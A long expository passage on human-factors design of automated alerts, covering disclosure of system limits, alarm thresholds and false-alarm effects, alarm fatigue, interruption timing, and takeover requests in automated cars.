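Telling people about a system's limitation may make them rely on it less without helping them judge when to rely on it. In the 2025 experiment on selective prediction described earlier, clinicians became more likely to miss a needed treatment when they learned that an AI had withheld a prediction. The message contained no information about the patient.

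A note saying that a recommendation doesn't account for wind leaves the recommendation in place, so it may affect pilots differently from giving them no recommendation. To test this, researchers would have to show pilots the same recommendations with and without the note, both on flights where wind changes the best route and on flights where it doesn't. If they tested only flights where wind matters, any note that made pilots less willing to accept the program's recommendations would look successful, even if pilots also rejected its good routes.

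### Omissions that nobody thought of

A system can disclose only the omissions that its designers, or checks they built into it, can identify. The cockpit assistant can disclose that it ignored the wind because somebody realised that wind was missing and wrote the message. If nobody thought about volcanic ash, the assistant will not mention it when a recommended path crosses an ash cloud. Listing some limits may make the unlisted ones harder to notice, because a pilot who reads "wind not considered" could reasonably assume that the assistant considered everything else.

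Designers can know that a program leaves something out and still not recognise every case this affects. Layton and colleagues knew that their program treated forecasts as certain, and built the third case around that weakness. They did not foresee that it would also matter in the first case, where the sketchers chose to stay further from the storm. They admitted that, as designers, they had made much the same mistake as the pilots who used the automatic version. If they had written notes in advance for the cases they thought the weakness affected, they would probably not have written one for the first case.

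A designer can partly get around this by having the system list the factors it used, as in "This route takes account of distance, terrain and air traffic." Software can produce that list from its actual inputs, so nobody has to imagine what is missing. A pilot who knows about an ash cloud can then see that ash isn't on the list. But noticing an omission takes knowledge and attention, and a busy pilot may have little attention to spare.

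Sometimes a recommendation leaves out how several problems combine. On 4 November 2010, an engine on Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380, broke apart soon after take-off from Singapore, and the debris damaged many of the aircraft's systems. Mosier and colleagues report that the crew spent a lot of time on the actions that the aircraft's monitoring system listed for each fault. The system often directed them to repeat actions they had already completed, while a fuel leak made the aircraft increasingly unbalanced. It couldn't evaluate the wider situation and adapt the list. The crew eventually set the list aside, worked out which systems they could still use, and used that to plan the landing.

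## Deciding whether an alert is worth sending

Pilots would soon stop reading a note about wind if it appeared on every recommended route, and people treat alarms similarly. A system that detects trouble therefore also needs a rule for which problems to report. Decision theory provides a simple rule, but that rule does not account for how people change their behaviour after a run of false alarms.

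### One threshold, two kinds of error

Signal detection theory describes how well a detector separates a signal from noise. For example, a monitor might measure the vibration of gearboxes. Failing gearboxes usually vibrate more than healthy ones, but their vibration levels overlap. The designer chooses the level above which the monitor sounds an alarm. Each check ends in one of four ways: a hit (an alarm for a real problem), a miss, a false alarm, or a correct rejection (silence when nothing is wrong).

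Lowering the threshold turns some misses into hits, but also some correct rejections into false alarms. To reduce both kinds of error at once, the designer needs a better detector, perhaps one with a second sensor. In the theory, d′ ("d-prime") measures the detector's quality as the distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations.

If a monitor's readings for problems and for healthy checks follow bell curves of the same width, a monitor that detects 99 per cent of problems and gives a false alarm on 5 per cent of healthy checks has a d′ of about 4. Raising its threshold until only 0.1 per cent of healthy checks cause an alarm reduces detection to 81 per cent. Keeping detection at 99 per cent with so few false alarms would require a d′ of about 5.4.

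### Why accurate alarms can be mostly false

The usefulness of an alarm also depends on how common the problem is. Suppose one check in 1,000 involves a real problem, and the monitor with 99 per cent detection and 5 per cent false alarms makes 100,000 checks. It detects 99 of the 100 problems, but it also gives false alarms on 5 per cent of the other 99,900 checks, which is 4,995. Only 99 of its 5,094 alerts, or about 2 per cent, are real. If the false-alarm rate were 0.1 per cent and detection stayed the same, there would be about 100 false alarms, and about half the alerts would be real.

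The same result follows from the odds. An alarm multiplies the odds of a problem by the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which here is 99 / 5, or about 20. That is strong evidence, but the odds start at 1 to 999, so the alarm raises them only to about 1 to 50.

Some real problems show up in far fewer than one check in 1,000. *Exploring the Relationship Between Continuously Monitored Vital Signs, Clinical Deterioration* covers 1,529 patients on general hospital wards, of whom 68 died, needed emergency surgery or went to intensive care. That is 4.4 per cent of the patients, but only one of these outcomes for every 148,000 minutes of monitoring. Patients can deteriorate for hours, so an alarm is justified in more than one minute in 148,000. Even so, a monitor that checks every minute has many chances to give a false alarm.

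### The cost-benefit rule

An alert with a 2 per cent chance of being real may still be worth sending if the problem is serious enough. Let p be the probability of a problem, given the evidence. Let C be the cost of a needless interruption and B the net benefit of a justified one, after subtracting the trouble of being interrupted. Compared with silence, an alert gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p, so it is worth sending when:

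p × B > (1 − p) × C

Collecting the terms in p gives:

p > C / (C + B)

If C is 1 and B is 50, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2 per cent; if C and B are equal, it is 50 per cent. *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* (Ugarov et al., 2026) notes that designers currently have no guidance on where to set the threshold beyond assuming that people weigh the two errors equally. When the problem is serious and the interruption is brief, that assumption would suppress most of the alerts worth sending.

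In the rule, p is the probability for the particular case, which can differ greatly from the average share of alerts that are real. The table applies C = 1 and B = 50 to the 100,000 checks. The first three rows show the same monitor at different thresholds.

| Monitor | Problems detected, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold giving 5% false alarms | 99 | 4,995 | 2% | −45 |
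| Threshold set by the rule | 89 | 307 | 22% | 4,143 |
| Threshold giving 0.1% false alarms | 81 | 100 | 45% | 3,950 |
| Better detector, 0.1% false alarms | 99 | 100 | 50% | 4,850 |

The lowest threshold does slightly more harm than good because many of its alerts come from readings that barely cross it, and only about one in 3,900 such readings indicates a real problem. The rule raises the threshold until a reading that barely crosses it has a 2 per cent chance of indicating a real problem. The average alert then has a 22 per cent chance, because most readings that cross the threshold are well above it.

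The rule also results in 11 misses. A designer who finds that intolerable must think B is greater than 50, and should use the larger value in the formula.

### Horvitz's scheduling assistant

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied this reasoning to software that offers help. In a mixed-initiative interface, either the person or the software can start the next step. Horvitz's example was LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that used each email a user opened to estimate the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It could do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment. Its classifier had initially learned from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling.

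Horvitz gives a utility, a value from zero to one, to each of four outcomes: the software acts or does not, and the user wants the service or does not. The expected utility of acting is a straight line when plotted against the probability that the user wants the service, and so is the expected utility of not acting. The lines cross at a threshold probability, p*. In the notation used above:

C = utility of not acting when the service is unwanted − utility of acting when it is unwanted

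B = utility of acting when the service is wanted − utility of not acting when it is wanted

Setting the two expected utilities equal gives p* = C / (C + B), the same rule as before.

The utilities can change with the situation. An unwanted interruption does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so C rises. If C rises from 1 to 5 while B stays at 50, the threshold rises from 2 to 9 per cent. A user in a hurry loses more when the software fails to help, so B rises and the threshold falls.

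Asking a question adds a third line and a second threshold. Suppose that, compared with silence, acting gains 10 points if the user wants the service and loses 10 if not, while asking gains 7 or loses 2. If p is the probability that the user wants the service, asking is better than silence when 7p > 2(1 − p), or p is above 22 per cent. Acting is better than asking when 3p > 8(1 − p), or p is above 73 per cent. The software should ask when p is between those two values.

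LookOut came with default utilities, and users could change them or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz timed how long several users read messages before calling up the calendar, but reported no test of whether the thresholds helped users.

The calculation is sound if the utilities are right, but someone has to estimate them. The benefit depends partly on whether the person already knows about the problem, as it did with the army assistant's alerts. A bigger weakness is that the rule treats each alert as a separate decision. It counts a needless alert as a loss of C, but leaves out that the person may pay less attention to the next one.

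### What a false alarm does to the next alert

The cry-wolf effect, in which people stop responding to warnings after too many false alarms, is named after Aesop's fable. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, use invented prices to argue that the shepherd boy's false alarms could be justified. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, responding costs $60. If a wolf kills three sheep worth $200 each, the loss is $600. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever the probability of a wolf exceeds 10 per cent, even if as many as 90 per cent of his warnings are false. In the fable, the villagers stopped responding when only about two in three had been false.

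Roulston and Smith then let the share of people who respond depend on the threshold for issuing a warning. In one of their cases, responding costs 1 per cent of the possible loss, high and low probabilities are about equally common, and people are fairly tolerant of false alarms. The usual rule would set the threshold at 1 per cent, but under their formula only about 40 per cent of people would then respond. A threshold of 30 per cent, the best in this case, raises that share to about 79 per cent and cuts the expected cost by more than half.

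The gain shrinks to less than 5 per cent when people respond only to near-certain warnings and such warnings are very rare. The formula for how people respond is also an assumption, and Roulston and Smith acknowledge that the real relationship is poorly understood.

*Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995) reports a laboratory experiment in which 138 students did a demanding task while alarms sounded, of which 25, 50 or 75 per cent were true. About 90 per cent of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, and most of the others responded to all the alarms or to none. If people can't tell which alarms are true, matching is a poor strategy when missing a real problem could do serious harm. With 75 per cent true alarms, it means ignoring a quarter of the real problems.

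Matching would change the ranking in the table of 100,000 checks. At the lowest threshold, people would respond to 2 per cent of alerts and deal with about two of the 99 problems detected. They would deal with about 20 of 89 at the rule's threshold and about 36 of 81 at the strict threshold. The strict threshold would do best of the three, even though the monitor detects the fewest problems there. This calculation applies the finding well outside the conditions of the experiment, where at least a quarter of the alarms were true, but it shows how far the simple rule can go wrong.

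### Compliance and reliance

People can respond to an unreliable aid in other ways than ignoring its alarms. Joachim Meyer distinguished two kinds of dependence on alerts, compliance and reliance. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler's *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* defines compliance as the tendency to act when an alert calls for action, and reliance as the tendency to refrain from acting while there is no alert. In principle, false alarms should reduce only compliance, because they make alerts less believable, and misses should reduce only reliance, because they make the absence of an alert less believable.

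Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a moving target under control while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge went out of its safe range in half of the 80 trials that counted. One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. The other two groups had aids that were right in 60 per cent of trials, and the students in these groups knew which kind of error to expect.

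| Aid | Errors in 80 trials | Time to respond to a failure after a true alert | Sensitivity to failures (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.91 s (same trials, no alert) | 3.03 |
| Perfect | none | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 32 false alarms | 1.69 s | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 32 misses | 0.37 s | 2.61 |

The aid that was prone to misses had the effects the theory predicts. Students responded to its alerts immediately, since it gave no false ones, and watched the gauge more closely when it was silent. The aid that was prone to false alarms reduced compliance but also reliance. Even while it was silent, students controlled the target worse than students with the perfect aid, apparently because they kept checking the gauge, which was unnecessary because this aid never missed a failure.

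Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are more noticeable than misses and may lower trust in the aid as a whole. The frequent sounds may also have been distracting in themselves. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, an earlier flight simulation study by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, recorded where participants looked. Frequent false alarms drew their attention towards the instruments the alarm monitored and away from their other tasks, but the performance measures lacked the statistical power to be conclusive.

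The conclusion that false alarms are worse than misses is tentative. In the gauge experiment, the difference between the two imperfect aids on the joystick task was not statistically significant. The students also risked nothing as serious as losing an aircraft when they missed a failure. The experiment does show that designers can't assume the brief interruption is the only harm a false alarm does.

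Professionals with another source of information may react differently. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined 497 alerts that warned controllers of aircraft coming too close together. Although 47 per cent were false, controllers at facilities with higher rates of false alerts did not respond to true ones more slowly or fail to respond more often. Controllers often acted before the alert appeared, so they were evidently following the traffic themselves rather than depending on the alert.

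Their alerts were also fairly good by the standards of the field. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62 per cent of conflict alerts and 91 per cent of low-altitude warnings at American en-route centres were nuisances. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts at a West African centre over 11 months to be false. The American finding that controllers did not start ignoring alerts may not hold where almost every alert is false.

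### Why a promise to report problems makes misses more dangerous

One danger of relying on a system to report problems is that people come to treat its silence as evidence that there are none. Suppose an operator working alone catches 80 of every 100 problems, then gets a monitor that detects 95. An operator who keeps checking just as carefully might catch four of the five problems the monitor misses, but one who stops checking will miss all five.

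Missing five problems is still better than missing the original 20, so it is reasonable for the operator to rely on the monitor. But the operator no longer catches any of the problems that the monitor misses, each of which used to have an 80 per cent chance of being caught. If the monitor detects only 70 problems, an operator who relies on it will miss 30, which is 10 more than without it.

The students whose aid missed 32 of 40 failures avoided this problem. They caught 95 per cent of the failures it missed, but they had advance warning and constant reminders, and their control of the target suffered. People who use a better monitor see much less evidence of its misses. At the strict threshold in the table, only about one in 5,250 checks without an alert misses a failure, so an operator could relax for a very long time before learning that relaxing was a mistake.

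In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) call apparent over-reliance a recognised source of bad outcomes. For example, an operator may fail to react to a problem because the computer gave no alert. Blaming the operator's complacency overlooks that the monitor was usually installed so the operator could attend to something else.

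An operator can't tell from silence alone whether a monitor has found nothing or has broken down. The robot assistants described earlier handled this by treating five seconds without a report as a problem.

### Alarm loads in hospitals and control rooms

In hospitals, frequent alarms can lead to alarm fatigue, in which staff become desensitised and respond late, inadequately or not at all. The 86 per cent false-alarm rate mentioned earlier dates from 1997, and recent figures vary with the definition. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites one study that classed 70.8 per cent of alarms as valid and another that classed only 16.9 per cent as properly triggered.

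Much of the disagreement is over whether an alarm must be useful as well as true. A true alarm may not be useful, for example if it reports a low oxygen reading that recovers before anyone reaches the bed. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets That Enhances Alarms* explains that the international standard for medical alarms counts an alarm as actionable if staff are expected to intervene within a certain time to prevent or counteract deterioration. In the studies the paper cites, fewer than 23 per cent of intensive care alarms meet that definition.

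Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, counted 396,011 alarms in three Swedish emergency departments over two months. The two larger departments had one every 30 seconds on average. About 85 per cent were technical alarms, usually caused by a sensor fault such as a loose electrode. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm the most severe alarms and 132 seconds to confirm less severe ones. The median for less severe alarms rose by a second for every 4.8 additional alarms an hour, while the median for the most severe rose by a second for every 128.

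This suggests that staff prioritize the alarms that matter most. But busy hours bring more patients as well as more alarms, so the delays may come from workload rather than distrust. Johansson and colleagues could not tell which alarms were false. In interviews, staff did describe ignoring repeated alarms from the same patient, and one nurse compared it to the boy who cried wolf. They also said some alarms went unanswered because each person thought a colleague was responsible, which a better threshold would not fix.

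*Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (Masabo, Waswa and colleagues, 2026) reports 565,413 alarms from 49 babies in a Kenyan newborn unit between October 2021 and December 2022. Of these, 87 per cent lasted 30 seconds or less. Half of the blood-oxygen readings were outside the default limits, and most of those were above the upper limit. The study's protocol recommended switching off the upper limit for babies who were not receiving extra oxygen, but staff did not do so consistently. Many of the alarms may therefore have come from a limit that did not apply to the baby.

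Masabo and colleagues recommend limits suited to each baby and a short delay before the alarm sounds. They cite earlier work in which a 15-second delay cut the number of alarms by 70 per cent. A delay filters out brief fluctuations, but it also delays every true alarm by the same amount, so its risk depends on how quickly a baby can come to harm.

Control rooms have long had similar problems. In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton, Harrison and colleagues cite older estimates of 50 to 300 alarms a minute during a major incident at a nuclear power station, and a 1983 study in which only 7 per cent of alarms led an operator to act. They tested whether people find important alarms more easily when there are fewer unimportant ones. Forty-five participants sorted messages that arrived every one, four or eight seconds. Targets made up 2, 6 or 10 per cent of the messages. Participants detected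 targets less well when messages arrived every second, but the share of targets made no significant difference.

This result may not contradict the cry-wolf experiments, because participants in this study had to classify every message and so could not ignore any. Each of the nine groups also had only five people, too few to rule out a modest effect. Stanton and colleagues describe an earlier control-room study that offers a more useful warning. An advanced display removed 80 per cent of the alarms, but operators took more control actions and needed longer to bring the situation under control. They may have been using the redundant alarms to follow what the plant was doing. If so, the designer who removed the alarms needed to provide that information another way.

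## Choosing the form and moment of an alert

An operator who hears an unexplained beep can't tell whether it matters more than their current work. They have to interrupt that work to find out whether the interruption was necessary. In *Graded and Multimodal Interruption Cueing in Support of Preattentive Reference*, Sarter (2005) credits this paradox to a 1995 paper by Woods. A better alert threshold would make such beeps rarer but no easier to judge.

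Woods, Patterson and Roth (1998), in *Can We Ever Escape from Data Overload*, quote two people who found alarms useless in an emergency. After lightning struck the Apollo 12 spacecraft, so many alarm lights came on that one mission controller found them "absolutely no help at all". An operator at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station would have liked to throw away the alarm panel because it gave no useful information during the accident there.

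Woods's answer was preattentive reference, which means judging a signal's importance without turning full attention away from the current task. He set three criteria for a signal that makes this possible:

1. People can pick it up while they carry on with what they are doing.
2. It carries information about what the interruption means and how much it matters.
3. People can evaluate it without focusing on it.

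A whistling kettle comes close to meeting all three. A cook chopping vegetables can tell from the sound that it is the kettle, and from the rising pitch that the water is nearly boiling, without looking up. A smoke alarm makes the same noise for burnt toast as for a house fire, so somebody has to go and look.

Making a signal louder solves only part of the problem. Sarter uses a classification by Latorella, who studied interruptions on flight decks. People may fail to notice a signal, notice it but misjudge its significance, or immediately stop their work to deal with something that could have waited. A louder signal helps with the first failure but probably makes the last more common. People respond well when they deliberately ignore the interruption or fit it in with their other work, and both require knowing something about it.

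### Grading the signal

Sarter's group tested whether such knowledge helps. Forty-eight people did a visually demanding air traffic control task while other tasks waited. One group of participants received no information about the waiting tasks. Another could ask how urgent each task was and which sense it would occupy, and a third received this information automatically. The third group controlled traffic better. But participants had to look away from the traffic to read the information on a screen, so the display did not meet Woods's third criterion.

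A likelihood alarm indicates how probable it is that a problem is real, for example by using different alerts for a possible, probable or certain failure. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested this idea in 1988 by having participants do a tracking task while also watching four numbers and deciding whether they indicated a "signal". A simulated monitor alerted participants to how likely a signal was. The researchers found that automated monitoring could improve performance on both tasks, and that likelihood alarms could help people divide their attention without necessarily adding to their attentional load.

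The cost-benefit rule for alerts explains why the grades might help. Suppose a monitor issues 100 alerts. Seventy are "possible", with a 10 per cent chance of being real, 20 are "probable", with a 50 per cent chance, and 10 are "almost certain", with a 90 per cent chance, so 26 of the 100 are real. A person with little else to do might find it worth checking anything above 5 per cent, and so would check every alert. A busy person might find it worth checking only those above 30 per cent. If all the alerts sounded the same, each would have a 26 per cent chance of being real, and the busy person should ignore them all. With the grades, that person can check the 30 stronger alerts and find 19 of the 26 real problems, and the monitor needs no information about their workload.

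Experiments on graded alerts have had mixed results. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* tested student pilots who did a tracking task similar to flying while an alert helped them watch for conflicting traffic. An alert with three levels was no better than one with two. But Sarter describes a driving-simulator study by Lee and colleagues in which graded collision warnings gave drivers a greater safety margin. Drivers trusted these warnings more and made fewer inappropriate responses to nuisance alarms. They were no more annoyed, although the graded system produced more alerts.

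Likelihood and urgency are also different. A battery may be certain to run out, but not for an hour, while a collision may be unlikely but only seconds away. If a stronger signal could mean either "more likely" or "sooner", people would have to stop and work out which.

The closing chevrons of Auto-GCAS, the ground-collision avoidance system, show only urgency. A pilot can see roughly how much time is left and how fast it is running out, whereas a warning that appeared five seconds beforehand would indicate the time left only at that moment. A similar display could show any quantity that is approaching a limit, such as the time until an autopilot runs out of authority.

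The chevrons work partly because they are on the head-up display, where the pilot is already looking. The turning control wheel on China Airlines Flight 006 was also a kind of graded display, but it was outside the captain's regular scan.

### Cues for the edge of vision and the skin

Pilots have a similar problem with an autopilot's mode, which many airliners show as a short label on a display. They often miss a change that they did not command. Sarter's *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams* describes two simulator studies of signals that don't require pilots to look directly at them. Instructor pilots flying a simulated modern airliner had to report uncommanded mode changes while also watching for events such as other traffic.

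The first study compared the usual label with a more conspicuous version and with a strip of light along the bottom of both screens. The second used small vibrating devices on the wrist. Pilots detected more mode changes with all the new cues, and did no worse at following the flight path or noticing other events. The difference between the vibrations and the visual cues was largest when pilots were busiest. Pilots then detected nearly every change and reacted faster with the vibrations, but still missed a considerable number with the peripheral visual cues. A follow-up study found that such visual cues are harder to detect against a moving background of similar colour, which is typical of a modern flight deck.

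The cues also indicated which of two kinds of mode change had occurred, the visual cues by colour and the vibrations by their location on the inner or outer wrist. Pilots misidentified one of 576 changes with the visual cues and seven of 168, or about 4 per cent, with the vibrations. The visual figure looks better than it is, because a pilot who misses a cue can't misidentify it. The studies used only two kinds of vibration, so they don't show how many a busy pilot could tell apart.

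In a later simulation of battlefield operations, Sarter's group let participants choose whether to send each other messages by sight, sound or touch. Participants preferred vibrations for critical events that needed an immediate response, such as the start of an ambush, and kept written messages mainly for things that could wait. They also thought four buzzes instead of two indicated urgency well. They chose touch partly because they rarely used it for anything else, so a buzz was unlikely to get lost among other signals. This advantage would shrink if every system on the flight deck used vibration.

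Speech can carry far more meaning than a buzz, but the listener has to wait for the words. Stanton and Baber found in *Comparing Verbal Media for Alarm Handling* that people took longer to respond to spoken alarms than to written ones, although the delay had minimal effect on how well they handled the faults. Speech may therefore suit a person who can't look at a screen and has a few seconds to spare.

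### The Navy's five levels

A workstation that receives hundreds of kinds of message needs a policy for choosing among these forms. Obermayer and Nugent, in *Human-Computer Interaction for Alert Warning and Attention Allocation Systems*, describe one from around 2000 for a US Navy workstation. The Navy wanted a future destroyer to have a crew of 95, nearly 80 per cent smaller than the crews of its Spruance-class ships, so each sailor would have to supervise several automated functions at once. For every message, the designer asks whether it should capture the operator's attention and how soon the operator must respond. The answers determine which of five levels the message gets.

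| Level | Intended effect | Example of a display |
|---|---|---|
| V | No interruption; the information is there if the operator wants it | An icon on a tab, filled in until the operator has viewed the message |
| IV | Little disruption; the operator decides whether and when to respond | A quiet sound, perhaps a short spoken message, and icons that lead to the details |
| III | Captures attention but leaves ample time to respond | A flashing screen border or menu bar |
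| II | Partly interrupts other work and needs a response soon | An urgent sound and a window in the centre of the screen |
| I | Stops all other work until the operator acknowledges the message or acts on it | The same sound and window, which blocks other tasks |

If equipment keeps switching between working and not working, a conventional system might interrupt the operator at every change. Obermayer and Nugent would make these changes a Level V message and show the current status in a fixed place. They would also let the operator postpone a message if it isn't too urgent, and have the system raise the message's level if the operator waits too long.

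The levels rank messages by how much they should intrude, but an intrusive signal can still be uninformative. If a flashing border doesn't also show which system is in trouble, the operator has to stop and find out, which is the problem Woods's paradox describes. Obermayer and Nugent acknowledge that none of their example displays had been extensively used or tested, so the scheme is a better guide to organising the decision than to how well operators perform with it.

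### Interrupt now, wait, or let the person choose

A clear alert can do harm if it arrives at the wrong moment. *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People* (McFarlane, 2002) gives the example of a Northwest Airlines crew who were preparing to leave Detroit when an air traffic controller interrupted their checklist with new taxiing instructions and a warning about possible windshear. The crew never went back to the checklist, took off without setting the flaps and crashed. Both parts of the message were relevant, but they interrupted a more important task.

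McFarlane compared four ways of timing interruptions. Thirty-six people played a video game in which they moved stretcher-bearers to catch people jumping from a building. Each trial lasted four and a half minutes and had 59 jumpers, each of whom had to bounce three times to reach safety. The computer also produced a small task of matching shapes or colours 80 times per trial. Each matching task hid the game while it was on the screen, but the game kept running.

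McFarlane prints one participant's scores as an example. They cover two trials under each condition, with 118 jumpers in all.

| Method | When matching tasks appeared | Jumpers saved |
|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | Never | 80 |
| Immediate | As soon as they arose | 46 |
| Negotiated | A flash of 0.15 seconds announced each one, and the player chose when to do it | 65 |
| Mediated | When few jumpers were on the screen, or when too many tasks were waiting | 46 |
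| Scheduled | Every 25 seconds | 39 |

The negotiated method gave the best overall performance across all 36 participants. Participants completed the matching tasks slightly sooner with the immediate method, which McFarlane recommends when small differences in timing are critical.

With the mediated method, the software waited for a quiet moment to interrupt, but participants did not save significantly more jumpers than with immediate interruptions. This may be because the software measured how busy they were only by counting the jumpers on the screen, while the players could also see where each jumper was. If there was one jumper, the software interrupted at once, even if that jumper was about to hit the ground, and it might hold a task back while several were still high in the air.

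Letting the person choose won't always work so well. McFarlane told participants that the game and the matching tasks were equally important, and every interruption was the same kind of task, so a blank flash gave them all the information they needed. An operator whose next alert could be a routine update or a fire can't sensibly decide when to take it from a blank flash alone. People may also put off an urgent task for too long, so the Navy scheme raises the level of a message the operator has postponed.

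### Waiting for a break

Software that can't judge workload well may still be able to recognise the end of a subtask, such as a completed checklist. This is often a better time to interrupt, because the person has less to remember and less unfinished work to return to. Other factors matter besides timing. McFarlane cites experiments by Gillie and Broadbent in which letting people review their work before turning to an interruption did not necessarily help them resume it. There was weak evidence that interruptions were more disruptive when they were complex or resembled the original task.

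Whether to wait depends on how quickly the message loses its value. Suppose that interrupting someone in the middle of a subtask costs 5 points in lost time and mistakes, and interrupting at the next break costs 1. Waiting then saves 4 points. If each minute of delay costs d points and the break is t minutes away, it is worth waiting when:

d × t < 4

The same calculation applies to the assistant in the guide by McDermott and colleagues, which holds back new sensor information for the two minutes until a critical process is complete, but does not hold back a reminder about a missed step. Interrupting loses 4 points, so the assistant should hold back any message whose delay loses less than 2 points a minute. If delaying the sensor information loses half a point a minute, waiting loses only 1 point, so the assistant should wait. If delaying the reminder loses 10 points a minute, waiting would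 lose 20, so the assistant should give it at once. The reminder also concerns the task the operator is already doing, so it probably disrupts less than a message about something else.

If the process overruns, the assistant has to recalculate using only the remaining wait, because the delay so far can't be recovered. If the process is now likely to take another ten minutes, holding the sensor information would lose 5 more points and save 4, so the assistant should deliver it now. It should also deliver the information now if it shows that the process itself is going wrong, because each minute of delay then loses many more points.

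These numbers are invented, and a real assistant would need estimates of them. McDermott and colleagues advise designers to interview experienced operators about which times are better for interruptions and what their busy periods look like. Interviews will work best for procedures with recognisable steps. Breaks are harder to find in work such as diagnosing a strange fault, where the person may not know how much is left to do.

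### How mission controllers judge the moment

Skilled people often manage this without estimating anything in points. Patterson, Watts-Perotti and Woods, in *Voice Loops as Coordination Aids in Space Shuttle Mission Control*, report more than 130 hours of observation during four shuttle missions and 27 simulations. Flight controllers wore headsets and typically listened to at least four audio channels at once, called voice loops. Everyone heard the loop on which the senior controllers spoke to the flight director. Each senior controller also had a loop for detailed discussion with a support team in another room, and other controllers could listen in.

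A controller who needed to speak to a colleague in another team would first listen to that colleague's support loop. The caller could gauge from the conversation how busy the colleague was and whether the problem being discussed was more important than the caller's own, then wait for a pause. If the caller misjudged the moment, the colleague could reply "Standby" and carry on. For a crisis, controllers had a rarely used call, "Break! Break!", that took priority over everything else.

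During the ascent of STS-76, the mechanical systems team noticed that the shuttle was losing hydraulic fluid. They worked out on their support loop that it was leaking at between 0.3 and 0.6 per cent a minute, and the senior controller then reported the leak to the flight director. Everyone knew that a leak of 1 per cent a minute would mean aborting the ascent, so they could tell from the report that there was no immediate change of plan. Meanwhile, the booster engine controller had an important update. Problems with the booster engine sensors had cut the previous mission short, so many of the other controllers were listening for news of the engines, but the booster controller waited until the discussion of the leak paused.

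The loops satisfied Woods's criteria because the controllers knew what to expect and could keep working until something didn't fit. To an outsider, four simultaneous conversations are mostly noise. Patterson and colleagues describe in detail what the judgement involved, but they did not measure how many bad interruptions the loops prevented.

An automated assistant usually has much less information to judge from. McFarlane's software had a count of jumpers, and a typical workstation might have keystrokes or the name of the open window. Software can now transcribe and summarise speech, so giving an assistant access to the voice loops would help. But the assistant would also need to know why so many controllers were listening for the engine report, and that the leak still mattered more. A quiet loop is also ambiguous, since the team may be idle or thinking hard. Human controllers sometimes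 misjudge this too, but a busy colleague can limit the disruption by replying "Standby", which isn't possible with a window that blocks the screen until someone clicks on it.

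## Handing control back in time

When an automated car is reaching its limit and is about to stop steering, it sends a takeover request, a message that the driver has to resume control. A driver at motorway speed can't postpone this message the way a busy mission controller can by answering "Standby". Researchers have measured drivers' responses to takeover requests in more than a hundred experiments, so this is probably the best-studied case of a machine reporting its own limit.

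A driver using partial automation must watch the road at all times and take over whenever necessary, even without a warning. With conditional automation, the car monitors the road while the driver reads or watches a film, so the system is safe only if the car can alert the driver in time to take over, or handle the situation itself if the driver doesn't respond.

### What happens during a takeover

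Suppose a car is driving itself at 110 km/h and detects that the lane markings end 300 metres ahead, a little under ten seconds away. It sounds a warning and displays a message. The driver has to notice the signal, work out what it means, look up, put down the phone and get hands and feet to the controls. The driver must then decide whether to brake or steer, and carry out that decision.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) defines the time budget as the time available before the automation reaches its limit. Takeover time runs from the request until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. If the car makes no request, takeover time runs from the start of the event that requires a takeover. Some researchers also time earlier steps, such as when the driver looks at the road and puts their hands on the wheel.

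A driver can complete all these steps and still not know how fast the car in the mirror is approaching. Rebuilding an understanding of the scene takes further time, which the takeover time doesn't include.

### Exits the car expects and failures it misses

The time budget depends mainly on how early the car can identify the limit. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers cars that keep their lane for long periods without driver input, distinguishes planned events from unplanned ones. Planned events, such as the motorway exit on the car's route, are known in advance, so the car can announce them minutes ahead. For unplanned events, such as roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a load falling from a lorry, the budget depends on how far the car's sensors reach, unless another vehicle or a roadside transmitter has sent a warning.

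The car may also fail to detect the problem, leaving the driver to notice it without a request. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers who received a request took control about 0.6 seconds sooner, on average, than drivers who did not. This difference probably understates the danger of an undetected failure, because the averages leave out participants who never reacted, and people in an experiment have more reason to expect trouble than drivers on an ordinary commute.

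Some undetected failures are easier for a driver to anticipate than others. Hopkins (2019) designed a simulator experiment to compare failures with and without outside cues. A driver who sees snow covering the lane markings has a reason to watch the steering, but has no such warning of a software fault on a clear, dry road. The UN regulation requires the system to check continuously for failures and to monitor the range of its sensors. These checks could reveal a radar blocked by mud, but not an error in interpreting the images from a working camera.

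### What UN Regulation No. 157 requires

The regulation applies on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. It calls a takeover request a transition demand. When the demand begins, the car must shut off anything the driver was watching or doing on its built-in displays. It must also operate equipment the driver needs to resume control, such as the wipers, demister and lights. The driver can override the system at any time.

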